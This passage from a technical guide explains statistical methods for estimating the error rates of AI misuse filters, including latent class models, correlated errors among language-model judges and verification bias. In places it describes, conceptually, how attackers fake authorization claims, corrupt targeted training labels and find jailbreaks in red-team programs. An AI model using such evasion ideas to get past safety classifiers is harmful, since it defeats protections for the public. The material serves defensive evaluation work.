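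Claiming authorization takes almost no effort, so a developer can't raise the threshold in the same way. In a hypothetical group, 60% of benign senders and 5% of malicious ones say they have permission. A filter that flags everyone who doesn't say so has a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 40%. Once people learn the rule, 90% of benign senders and 80% of malicious ones say they have permission. The filter hasn't changed, but its false positive rate falls to 10% and its sensitivity to 20%.

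The 2024 models in the student defense competition refused requests with such claims more often, so attackers had no reason to include them. Once a developer corrects that behavior, attackers can gain by making such claims, and error rates measured before the correction no longer apply.

The labels and the filter can be wrong about the same senders. If annotators also trust the claim, they will label 80 of every 100 malicious senders as benign. The filter flags the other 20, so its measured sensitivity is 100% while its true sensitivity is 20%. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) warns of this kind of disguise, in which sophisticated actors make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. The company plans to give professional biologists access through a separate trusted route.

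Signals stay useful longer when they are hard to fake or when faking them means giving something up. When Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam from a Brazilian social network, they assumed that a spammer loses money by removing a harmful link, because the message no longer serves its purpose. Verified employment is similarly harder to fake than a written claim about an employer, though a stolen login makes it easier. Keeping the rule secret offers limited protection, since details leak and outsiders can learn a lot from the verdicts.

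Some responses to a rule are honest. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) models people whose actions change the underlying fact as well as the signal. A tester who gets written permission because the filter requires it is then authorized, so a label that records authorization should change, though one that records purpose may not need to.

The developer should therefore date each validation and list the signals that senders can easily change. The developer can then track how often each signal appears, without knowing anyone's intent. If claims of authorization rise from 10% to 30% of requests in the month after a policy change, the developer should repeat the validation.

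### Appeals, reports and training labels

Appeals can correct wrongful blocks but not missed attacks, because an attacker whose request got through won't complain. Attackers can also appeal correct blocks, and a reviewer who believes them will record the case as a confirmed false positive.

TREC, a series of search-software evaluations run by the US standards agency NIST, has used both appeals and independent checks to address labeling errors. Reviewers judged which documents were relevant to a legal case, and the organizers scored teams against those judgments. Teams could appeal a judgment to a senior authority and did so for 966 of 13,339 documents, according to the software company OrcaTec (2009). But a team has little reason to appeal a mistake that helps it. According to NIST, the organizers of the 2010 evaluation sent 10% of the documents for each topic to more than one reviewer, without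 relying on complaints, and used the agreement between reviewers to estimate and correct for labeling error.

One-sided feedback can weaken a detector even if nobody is dishonest. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, studied nine years of changes to a public collection of rules for detecting cyberattacks. When a rule raises too many false alarms, an analyst adds an exclusion that makes the rule ignore the circumstance causing them. Analysts added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% were still in force after three years. Exclusions lasted just as long when the rule was the only one covering a particular attack technique. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran explain that someone is responsible for adding an exclusion when false alarms appear, but nobody is responsible for removing it later. A developer who turns accepted appeals into permanent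 "benign" labels could easily have the same problem, so those labels should have a date for rechecking.

Mass reports push labels the other way, toward malicious. A group that dislikes a researcher can report the researcher's account as malicious until a moderator bans it, and the ban then becomes a label. Fifty reports from one coordinated group may contain no more information than one, so a developer shouldn't count them as independent judgments.

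Tampering with training labels is harder to notice. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) found that one small moderation model lost only about 0.8 points of F1 for every 10% of its training labels that the researchers corrupted. That result is reassuring about random errors, but it is weak evidence about errors someone chose deliberately. In a set of 100,000 examples, 200 might concern one dangerous kind of request. Corrupting those 200 labels would change only 0.2% of the total and barely move the overall score, but it could perhaps change most of what the filter learns about that kind of request. If the test labels came from the same source, the test might not show the damage either.

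To limit the harm, a developer can record where each label came from and compare filters trained with and without each source. An appeal or report should prompt a blind review instead of becoming a label directly. The developer also needs a test set that outsiders can't influence, drawn at random from traffic and labeled by people who don't handle complaints.

### Why red-team results come as discovery rates

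Developers pay red-teamers to attack the filter, so the purpose of their attempts is known. The share of these attempts that the filter blocks still doesn't measure its sensitivity, because sensitivity refers to a defined population of malicious cases, and red-teamers choose their own. For example, a red-teamer who sends 1,000 variations of an idea the filter already blocks raises the blocked share without making the filter any better.

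Developers can instead count the distinct serious weaknesses that testers find and divide by the amount of testing. Cunningham and colleagues did this because testers had put different amounts of effort into attacking each system. They gave testers eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack revealed a serious weakness if it got answers to at least six of them, each scoring at least half as high as an unprotected model's answer on a grading rubric.

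| System | Serious failures | Queries | Failures per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, which checked prompts and replies separately | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| One classifier that read replies together with prompts | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Later two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 |

The two-stage system's rate is less than half the older system's, but the counts are small. If the two were equally easy to break and each discovery were independent, chance would produce a split at least this favorable to the two-stage system about 11% of the time. For the final system, one failure in 198,000 queries is compatible with a true rate as high as 0.028 per thousand, which is above the older system's figure.

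Cunningham and colleagues also changed the test before running it on the two-stage system. They replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with grading rubrics, and shifted the rewards toward attacks that worked on more questions. The samples may have made failures easier to find, and the new questions may have made it either easier or harder. The query count also left out users whom the classifiers refused 5% of the time or less, to exclude people who weren't really testing, so the denominator depends partly on how often the classifiers refuse.

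In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain that such figures can be compared only if they measure the same quantity and measure it accurately. They criticize one published comparison that gave one attack method 392 tries per question and the other only one. If a single try succeeds 1% of the time, at least one of 392 independent tries succeeds 98% of the time, so the method with more tries could look far stronger without being any better.

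Errors in judging whether attacks succeeded can also create a difference between two systems' measured success rates. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on both systems, and an automated judge labels 80% of each system's replies correctly. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. Language models also graded the answers in the tests by Cunningham and colleagues, so a fair comparison would need the graders' error rates for each system.

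Even when measured perfectly, the discovery rate differs from the chance that a real attack gets through. An attacker can reuse a weakness after finding it once, so one failure in 198,000 queries could lead to any number of successful requests. An attack that gets answers to only five of the eight questions doesn't count as serious, though a real attacker might need just one answer. The rate also contains no information about benign users.

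In red teaming, one working attack proves that a weakness exists, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the system is secure. In the paid program, no single attack got detailed answers to all eight questions from the two-stage system. Expert testers outside the program later found attacks that worked broadly against the same system, though the testers needed substantial effort and automated tools.

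## Estimating error rates from several imperfect signals

A developer usually has more than one source of evidence about a request, such as the filter's output, an annotator's label and perhaps a fraud flag on the account. Each is wrong at an unknown rate. Medical statisticians face the same problem when no test detects a disease perfectly, and they estimate each test's error rates from how often the tests agree.

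Treating the best signal as the truth can distort the error rates measured for the others. Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests are malicious, and a filter and an annotator each have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, with unrelated mistakes. The annotator labels 180 requests malicious, 90 of them correctly. The filter flags 81 of those 90 and 9 of the 90 mislabeled requests, for a total of 90 out of 180. Its sensitivity measured against the annotator's labels is therefore 50%, although its true sensitivity is 90%.

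A latent class model assumes that each request belongs to one of two hidden classes. It estimates the sizes of the classes and the error rates of all the signals together, without treating any signal as the truth.

### Counting equations and unknowns

Two signals sort requests into four groups: flagged by both, by only the first, by only the second, or by neither. The four proportions add up to 100%, so only three can vary freely. But there are five unknowns: the prevalence, and the sensitivity and specificity of each signal.

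Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, solved this by applying the same two tests in two populations with different prevalence. The second population adds three proportions but only one unknown, its own prevalence, if the tests make errors at the same rates in both places. A third signal in a single population also makes the numbers match:

| Signals | Populations | Free proportions | Unknowns |
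|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 15 | 9 |

In general, R signals in S populations give (2ᴿ − 1) × S proportions from which to estimate 2R + S unknowns. A model is identifiable if the data could determine its unknowns, given enough cases. Having at least as many proportions as unknowns is necessary for this but doesn't guarantee it.

Hui and Walter tried their method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the school group and 71.7% of the sanatorium group were infected, and that the two tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of infected people. As a check, they compared these miss rates with the results for 362 patients in the sanatorium study whose tuberculosis a laboratory culture had confirmed. The rates for those patients were similar, at 3.0% and 3.3%.

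### The assumptions

The method relies on three assumptions:

- The signals' errors are independent given the truth. Among malicious requests, learning that one signal missed a request says nothing about whether another did, and the same holds for false alarms among benign requests.
- With two populations, each signal has the same error rates in both. A developer might compare verified and unverified accounts, but attackers who went to the trouble of getting verified may also write more carefully, which would lower the filter's sensitivity in that group.
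- The signals are better than chance, meaning that sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 100%. Without this assumption, every solution has a mirror image. If a prevalence of 10%, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% fit the data, so do 90%, 20% and 10%, because swapping the names of the two classes changes nothing in the counts.

Independence is the hardest assumption to defend. Hui and Walter considered it reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Their example used two skin tests, which are much more alike. The culture check covered only missed infections, not false alarms.

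### The three-signal model

Call the signals A, B and C, write π for the prevalence, and write Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity. The model gives one equation for each pattern of flags. For requests that A and B flag and C doesn't, it is

P(A and B flag, C does not) = π × Se_A × Se_B × (1 − Se_C) + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp_A) × (1 − Sp_B) × Sp_C

The first term covers malicious requests and the second covers benign ones. Within each class the probabilities simply multiply, because the model assumes independence.

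A validator can solve these equations by looking at how often the signals agree beyond chance. Write J for a signal's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, and write c_AB for the share of requests that A and B both flag, minus the product of their separate flag rates. If A and B have nothing in common except that both track intent, then

c_AB = π(1 − π) × J_A × J_B

The same formula holds for c_AC and c_BC. These three numbers determine each J once the prevalence is known. To get the prevalence, the validator needs a three-way version of the same quantity. Score each signal 1 if it flags a request and 0 if it doesn't, subtract its flag rate, multiply the three results and average over all requests. Call the average T. Under the model,

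T² / (c_AB × c_AC × c_BC) = (1 − 2π)² / (π(1 − π))

The J terms have cancelled, so only π is unknown. The equation's two solutions add up to 1 and are the mirror images mentioned above. Each signal's sensitivity is then its flag rate + (1 − π) × J, and its specificity is (1 − its flag rate) + π × J.

*Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) extends this idea to three or more signals. It puts their pairwise covariances in a matrix, where each off-diagonal entry is the product of two numbers, one for each signal. A spectral method, which finds the leading eigenvector, can recover those numbers. The method still requires independent errors, and more than half of the signals must be better than chance.

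### Dawid and Skene's iterative estimate

The most common method is older. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published it in 1979, and it works by alternating between guessing the labels and guessing the error rates:

1. Give each request a starting probability of being malicious, such as the share of signals that flag it.
2. Estimate the error rates as if those probabilities were fractions of a case. The prevalence is the average probability. A signal's sensitivity is the sum of the probabilities over the requests it flagged, divided by the sum over all requests. Its specificity comes from the same calculation with the probabilities of being benign and the requests it left alone.
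3. Recalculate each request's probability from the new error rates, using Bayes' rule.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In step 3, suppose the current estimates are 10% for prevalence and 90% for every sensitivity and specificity. For a request that two of the three signals flag, the malicious term is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0081, and the benign term is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0081. The probability of malice is therefore 50%, whereas a majority vote would call the request malicious. The procedure can stop at a local optimum, so it is worth running from several starting points. Jaffe and colleagues suggest using the spectral estimate as one of them.

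Jung and Lease (2012), in *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels*, tested a version of this method on ten classifiers from a TREC search evaluation. They estimated each classifier's scores from the classifiers' own labels, then compared the estimates with scores based on expert labels. The two correlated highly for three of the four measures. However, a simpler method typically did as well. It took the label of a randomly chosen classifier as the truth for each example and averaged the scores over 1,000 such sets of labels. A high correlation also doesn't show that the estimates are right, because estimates that were 20 points too high for every classifier would still correlate perfectly with the true scores.

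### When the model finds vocabulary instead of intent

For intent classifiers, the main danger is that the hidden class turns out to be something else. Take 20,000 invented requests, 10% of them malicious. Attack vocabulary, such as "payload" or "exploit", appears in 80% of the malicious requests and 20% of the benign ones:

| | Attack vocabulary | No attack vocabulary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
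| Malicious | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Benign | 3,600 | 14,400 | 18,000 |
| Total | 5,200 | 14,800 | 20,000 |

Signals A and B both detect the vocabulary, with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Signal C tracks intent itself at 90% and 90%, perhaps from account records, and its mistakes have nothing to do with vocabulary. The validator sees only the flags and fits the three-signal model:

| | Model's estimate | True value for intent |
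|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 26% | 10% |
| Sensitivity of A and B | 95% | 77% |
| Specificity of A and B | 95% | 77% |
| Sensitivity of C | 35% | 90% |
| Specificity of C | 88% | 90% |

The estimates are all correct if the hidden class is requests that contain attack vocabulary. The prevalence is the share of requests with this vocabulary, 5,200/20,000 = 26%. A and B are built to detect this vocabulary at 95%. C flags 90% of the 1,600 malicious requests with the vocabulary and 10% of the 3,600 benign ones. That is 1,440 + 360 = 1,800 of 5,200, so its apparent sensitivity is 35%. Among the 14,800 requests without the vocabulary, C flags 360 malicious and 1,440 benign ones, or 12%, so its apparent specificity is 88%.

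The true figures for A and B come from following each kind of sender. A malicious sender uses attack vocabulary 80% of the time, and A then flags the request with probability 95%. The other 20% of the time, A flags it by mistake with probability 5%:

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.77

A benign sender avoids the vocabulary 80% of the time, so the same sum gives a specificity of 77%.

The model fits perfectly because the three signals are independent once you know whether a request contains the vocabulary. For example, A and B both flag 4,730 requests, which is exactly what the vocabulary solution predicts: 5,200 × 0.95² + 14,800 × 0.05² = 4,730. If the signals were instead independent given intent, their true error rates would predict only 2,000 × 0.77² + 18,000 × 0.23² = 2,138. Because A and B flag the same requests far more often than their shared connection to intent can explain, the model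 fits the data with a class that represents vocabulary instead of intent.

Starting Dawid and Skene's procedure from the true values doesn't help. After one round, A's estimated sensitivity rises from 77% to 89% and C's falls from 90% to 81%. After two rounds, C's is down to 63%. A developer who trusted the final estimates would probably discard C, the only signal of the three that tracks intent directly.

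Using two populations has the same problem. If 10% of one group and 30% of another are malicious, attack vocabulary appears in 26% and 38% of their requests. Hui and Walter's method, applied to A and B, would report 26% and 38% as the prevalences and again estimate that both signals are 95% accurate. Neither version has a spare equation that could reveal the mistake.

The simulation study *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that the simple model, even when it wrongly assumes independence, does much better than treating an imperfect test as perfect. In the vocabulary example, it does only slightly better. The model estimates C's sensitivity at 35%, compared with 32% if the validator took A as the truth. The true value is 90%.

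### Why two language-model judges rarely count as two signals

Two language models that read the same requests are likely to behave like A and B. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much models' errors overlap. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% that independence would imply.

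A standard formula converts the overlap into an effective number of independent judges. If n judges have an average correlation r between their errors, then

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With r = 0.391, Kohli's nine judges are equivalent to 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more similar judges can't raise this number above 1/r, which is about 2.6 here. The panel's accuracy on this task was 72%, and Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached 94%. Across four datasets, neither Dawid and Skene's method nor accuracy-weighted voting closed more than 11% of such gaps.

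More accurate models can share more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time on one dataset, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. On a safety dataset the correlation was 0.60. The models come from three different companies, so choosing judges from different providers isn't enough to make their errors independent. In a separate panel of smaller models, judges with the same style of prompt shared no more errors than judges with different styles, which suggests that rewording the instructions wouldn't reduce shared errors much.

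Adding weaker models reduced the overlap. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small open-weight ones, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the combined panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models. Making errors more independent helps in estimating error rates, but it doesn't necessarily produce better labels.

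Shared errors are even more likely for intent because judges that see only the text will tend to be wrong about the same attackers, as with the 1,000 identical messages. This holds however differently their developers trained them.

Signals from different sources are more likely to be independent. The text could supply one signal, payment records a second, and an investigator's findings about earlier activity a third. Evans (2022), in *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data*, says that two classifiers shouldn't err for the same reasons. Even classifiers that use different algorithms can easily share causes of error. For example, Evans trains two kinds of classifier on the same labeled data, so any mistakes in those labels could affect both.

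In the vocabulary example, the validator could replace B with D, a signal from a third source with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity for intent. A, C and D are independent given intent, so the model would recover the correct prevalence of 10% and put A at 77%. Dropping a redundant signal can therefore help more than adding another.

### Models that allow dependent errors

A validator can also keep all the signals and include correlations between their errors in the model. *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco, 2016) gives two reasons medical tests share errors: they may have a similar biological basis, or they may all detect severe cases more easily than mild ones. The second reason also applies to intent, since every signal detects blatant requests more easily than careful ones.

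The difficulty is knowing which errors to connect. Keep A, B and C and add D. There are now 15 free proportions for 9 unknowns, so the validator can check the fit, and with enough data the independence model will fail. But two corrected models fit perfectly:

- The class is intent, and A and B share errors. The prevalence is 10%.
- The class is vocabulary, and C and D share errors. The prevalence is 26%.

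Collecting more requests can't show which model is right, because both predict exactly the same proportions. Subtil and colleagues report that Albert and Dodd made this point about medical tests, where models with different forms of dependence can fit equally well but give different estimates of accuracy. *Latent Class Analysis*, on tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, adds that researchers can rarely tell two common forms of dependence apart with ten or fewer tests.

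Standard checks of fit can flag the wrong pair of signals as sharing errors. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests, only the first two of which shared errors, in 504 settings with 1,000 datasets each. Three common checks identified the right pair in 10% to 12% of datasets and wrongly flagged the other pair in about 50% to 65%. The vocabulary example suggests that this can happen when the hidden class shifts toward what A and B share, which leaves the unexplained agreement between C and D. A validator might then discard C or D, the signals that track intent.

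The choice of model matters a lot in simulations. Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues (2025), in *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy*, compared three models on five tests with known error rates:

- The independence model allows no shared errors.
- The latent trait model gives each case one extra hidden number, which can stand for how obvious the case is and affects all the tests.
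- The multivariate probit model gives every pair of tests its own correlation within each class.

In one setting the tests had sensitivities of 55% to 70%, and some pairs shared many more errors than others. With 3,000 cases, the 95% intervals contained the true sensitivity only 29% of the time for the independence model and 53% to 69% of the time for the latent trait model. But the latent trait model's estimates were less accurate on average. Its typical error, summed over sensitivity and specificity, was over 13 points, compared with about 9 for the independence model. The latent trait model was also slightly less accurate with 3,000 cases than with 300, so extra data didn't correct for the wrong assumption.

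The multivariate probit model did best, with typical errors of 4 to 5 points under its best settings. Those settings included prior information about one test's accuracy and limits on the correlations. The model needs such additions because, with five tests, it has 11 ordinary unknowns and 20 correlations to estimate from only 31 free proportions.

Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log-Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, similarly found, using another type of model, that including the correct dependencies improved the estimates substantially. When they didn't specify which tests depended on each other, and used priors that pushed unnecessary correlations toward zero, the calculations often failed to converge in the complex cases. A developer should therefore use knowledge of how the signals work to decide which ones probably share errors before looking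 at the model's fit.

### Outside information and investigated cases

An informative prior is a probability distribution that expresses what the validator already believes about an unknown. It can make up for missing equations. In the vocabulary example, suppose earlier tests had established that C has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. C flags 18% of all requests, so

0.18 = 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π), which gives π = 10%

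C's overlap with A then gives an estimate of 77% for A, without any assumption about A and B. But the estimate depends on the prior being accurate. If the validator believed C's specificity was 95%, the same equation would give a prevalence of 15%. Priors from an old test set can easily be wrong in this way once attackers change their methods.

Evans uses priors to estimate five unknowns from two classifiers on one dataset of 150 cases, and reports a prevalence of 29.6% with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. That standard deviation is too small to be right, because the standard error would be about 3.7 points even if the true class of all 150 cases were known. The calculation is worth checking before reusing the example.

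Thoroughly investigating a few cases is often the best remedy. A and B both flag 4,730 of the 20,000 requests, and the vocabulary solution puts 99% of these in the hidden class. But a malicious request gets both flags with probability 0.8 × 0.95² + 0.2 × 0.05² = 0.7225, so only 1,445 of the 4,730, or 31%, are actually malicious. If the validator picked ten of them at random and established the senders' intent, the investigation would find about three malicious senders instead of the roughly ten predicted by the model.

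The investigators must use evidence beyond the text, or they may repeat the mistake of A and B. They also need to choose cases at random within each pattern of flags, because tips and complaints lead to unusual cases. A few investigations are much less informative about requests that no signal flags. In the example, only about 37 of these 11,741 requests are malicious, so investigating ten would almost certainly find no malicious ones.

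*Latent Class Analysis* proposes including such verified cases in the model as a partial gold standard. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set to estimate each judge's accuracy and find mistakes the judges share. The verified cases then help establish what the hidden class means, while the unlabeled cases make the estimates more precise.

### Reporting a range

Sometimes the validator can't defend any particular form of dependence. It is then better to report a range than to choose one model and publish its answer. Mattner and Mattner (2012), in *Confidence Bounds for the Sensitivity Lack of a Less Specific Diagnostic Test*, show how much a single defensible assumption can establish. They compared a quick test for a gut infection with a slower one that first grows the bacteria from the sample. On 256 samples, the results were:

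| | Slow test positive | Slow test negative |
|---|---|---|
| Quick test positive | 22 | 4 |
| Quick test negative | 20 | 210 |

The only assumption is that the slow test is at least as specific as the quick one, so errors need not be independent and neither test need be perfect. Since the slow test produces no more false positives on average, its extra positives must come from infected patients whom the quick test misses. The quick test's sensitivity is therefore at most 83%, with 95% confidence. If at most 15% of the samples were infected, the slow test's sensitivity is also at least 21 percentage points higher than the quick test's.

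A developer could use the same reasoning if it is clear that investigators flag fewer benign users than the filter does. The result would be an upper limit on the filter's sensitivity, not an estimate of it.

The validator can also get a range by fitting every form of dependence they consider plausible and reporting the lowest and highest estimates. For signals A, B, C and D, the two models that fit perfectly give a prevalence of 10% or 26%, a sensitivity for A of 77% or 95%, and a sensitivity for C of 90% or 35%. Other models are possible, so the full range could be wider. The validator should also state which models they considered, because a confidence interval from any one of them covers only sampling error.

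## Using what happened afterward as evidence of intent

Developers can use a few investigated cases to correct a statistical model's mistakes, and they often look for these cases among users whose later conduct became known. But known outcomes are rare, and the filter affects which ones become known.

### What each outcome is worth

Developers can use at least six kinds of outcome as labels. These grades are rough:

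| Outcome | Delay | Coverage | Closeness to intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed attack | Days to months | Low: a victim must notice, and someone must trace the attack to an account | High, if the account's owner sent the requests |
| Investigator's finding | Days to weeks | Only the cases someone chose to examine | Medium to high, depending on the evidence beyond the text |
| Ban | Minutes to weeks | High among flagged accounts, low elsewhere | Low to medium: developers ban accounts for many reasons |
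| Fraud chargeback | Weeks to months | Only paid accounts | Low |
| Confession | Unpredictable | Very low | High, if it is true |
| Conviction | Often years | Very low | High for crimes that require proof of purpose or knowledge |

A chargeback is a payment that a bank takes back from a merchant after the cardholder disputes it. It suggests that someone used a stolen card, but the thief may only have wanted free access to a chatbot, and honest customers also dispute charges they have forgotten.

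Delay also causes errors, because an attacker looks benign until the outcome is observed. Suppose investigators confirm half of all eventual attackers within three months and nearly all within a year. A validator who labels accounts after three months will record the other half as benign, and any of those that the filter flagged will count as false positives. It helps to give every account the same follow-up period and to report its length.

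### Harm without intent, and intent without harm

The hired tester had no bad purpose but locked out 3,000 customers, while a login code stopped the thief's attempt to steal before it did any harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations the company disrupted, describes a real case, the Soviet biological weapons program Biopreparat. It employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Labeling them by the program's results would mark them all as malicious.

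The same report describes a user in Iran who built fake login pages, a keylogger and tools for stealing mailboxes. According to Anthropic, this user used its model Claude to build and test the tools, not to run live operations. The purpose is fairly clear, but a validator who waited for a victim's report might never get one.

### Blocked requests have no outcome

If a filter correctly blocks a thief who then gives up, no theft follows, so the block looks like a mistake. Courts have the same problem with bail. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a judge who refuses bail never finds out what the defendant would have done if released. A model trained on the remaining outcomes therefore covers a narrower set of cases than its developers intended. A misuse filter trained this way would predict harm among requests that the old filter allowed,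 not among all requests.

*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes this problem from work for a small-loans company. Repayment records showed whether the new model was right when it was stricter than the loan officers, but not when it would have approved a loan that an officer had refused, because that loan was never made.

The gap limits what a developer can learn by running a new filter over old logs. Suppose the old filter blocked 500 of 10,000 requests, and the new one would allow 200 of those. The new filter makes 200 more errors on them than the old one if all 200 would have led to attacks, and 200 fewer if none would have. The developer can't use the records to narrow this range of 400 errors, which is 4% of all requests, without a further assumption.

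A randomized trial of two live filters does better. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues: the difference in errors between two live systems is measurable even though neither system's blocked cases have outcomes. Suppose a developer randomly assigns 50,000 accounts to each filter:

| | Accounts blocked | Attacks by accounts it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 500 | 40 |
| Filter B | 600 | 30 |

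Random assignment gives both groups about the same number of would-be attackers, M. Filter A must have blocked M − 40 of them and filter B M − 30, so B caught 10 more. Of A's 500 blocks, 500 − (M − 40) = 540 − M were wrong, and of B's 600, 600 − (M − 30) = 630 − M were wrong, so B also blocked 90 more people who wouldn't have attacked. Because M cancels out of both comparisons, the developer can tell which filter is better for a given trade-off between missed attacks and wrong blocks, but can't tell how many attackers either filter caught or how many people it wrongly blocked.

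This method works for loans because lenders record nearly every default, but developers trace only some attacks. If they traced half, the 10 additional attackers traced to B's blocks would mean B had caught about 20 more. The method also assumes that one account's treatment doesn't affect another's, which is false if an attacker blocked in one group opens an account in the other.

Where outcomes are missing, some researchers use expert judgment instead. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) studies child-maltreatment hotlines, where staff see an outcome only for the calls they decide to pursue. Its method combines observed outcomes with the decisions of experts who are consistent. In simulations, this method did best in every setting except the one that represented its failure mode. When judging intent, experts might consistently misread the same kind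 of request. The method would then treat their wrong labels as reliable in cases where no outcome exists to contradict them.

Retraining a filter on the outcomes of the cases it accepted can make a gap in its training data permanent. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which every model in a wide range accepts only one type of case, and all of those cases turn out the same way. The data never include the other type, however often the developer retrains.

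### Investigating only what the filter flags

Investigators have limited time, so they usually start with flagged accounts. Medical researchers call the resulting error verification bias. Doctors mostly order the definitive test for patients whose first test was positive, so they seldom discover the patients the first test missed.

In a hypothetical month, the filter screens 100,000 accounts and flags 1,000. Investigators examine all the flagged accounts and find that 300 are malicious. Nobody examines the other 99,000, but reports from victims and other companies reveal 20 malicious accounts among them. The filter caught 300 of the 320 known malicious accounts, so its sensitivity appears to be 94%.

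The developer then investigates 1,000 unflagged accounts chosen at random and finds 2 malicious ones. That is 0.2%, which implies about 198 in the whole unflagged group, including most or all of the 20 already known. A correction by Begg and Greenes turns this into a new estimate. Write N₁ and N₀ for the numbers of flagged and unflagged accounts, and p₁ and p₀ for the malicious share that investigators find in each group:

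corrected sensitivity = (N₁ × p₁) / (N₁ × p₁ + N₀ × p₀)

= (1,000 × 0.30) / (1,000 × 0.30 + 99,000 × 0.002) = 300 / 498 ≈ 60%

The 94% was only an upper limit, because the 20 reported accounts were the fewest the filter could have missed.

Pooling the 2,000 investigated accounts would be worse. They consist of 302 malicious accounts, 300 of them flagged, and 1,698 benign ones, 998 of them unflagged. Pooling would give a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 59%, compared with 60% and 99.3% after correction. Precision doesn't need correcting. As *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* points out, predictive values stay unbiased if the test result alone determines who gets the definitive test. Here, precision is 30% with or without the correction.

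Cronin and Vickers (2008) give a medical example with the same pattern in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Of 500 patients in an imaging study, 100 had abnormal images, and 75 of those had a biopsy, which found disease in 50. Of the 400 with normal images, 40 had a biopsy, which found disease in 5. Using only the biopsied patients gives a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 58%. Correcting for the patients who had no biopsy gives 57% and 91%.

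The correction depends heavily on a few cases. In the account example, one more or one fewer discovery changes the answer a lot:

| Malicious accounts found in the audit | Implied number missed | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% (impossible, given the 20 known misses) |
| 1 | 99 | 75% |
| 2 | 198 | 60% |
| 3 | 297 | 50% |
| 4 | 396 | 43% |

If an audit of 1,000 unflagged accounts finds 2 malicious ones, the 95% interval for the malicious share is 0.02% to 0.72%. That corresponds to 24 to 713 missed accounts and a sensitivity of about 30% to 93%. If the true share is 0.2%, an audit of 1,000 accounts finds no malicious ones about 14% of the time. Investigating 10,000 unflagged accounts and finding 20 malicious ones would narrow the sensitivity range to roughly 50% to 71%, though using the filter's scores to choose the sample can reduce that work.

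Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in published research. One study of a test for cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it had found no missed cases, and a single missed case would have lowered the figure to 70%. They also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which 10% got the definitive test. The corrected results were right on average, but each study was about as precise as a fully verified study of 100 people.

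One of the correction's two assumptions is that, within the flagged and unflagged groups, the investigated accounts resemble the rest. Adding the 20 reported accounts to the random audit would break this assumption, because people reported them for being malicious. The audit would then seem to contain 22 malicious accounts out of 1,020, and the corrected sensitivity would fall to about 12%. If investigators also follow up complaints, the validator can apply the correction separately to accounts with and without a complaint. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* describes a version that uses such extra information, but it works only if someone recorded that information. When decision-makers act on facts missing from the data, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers a range instead of a single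 value.

The other assumption is that investigators find the truth, which is harder to defend for intent than for cancer. If they recognize only half of the malicious accounts in the audit, it contains 4 rather than the 2 they found, and sensitivity is 43% instead of 60%.

### What happened when researchers scored polygraphs by confessions

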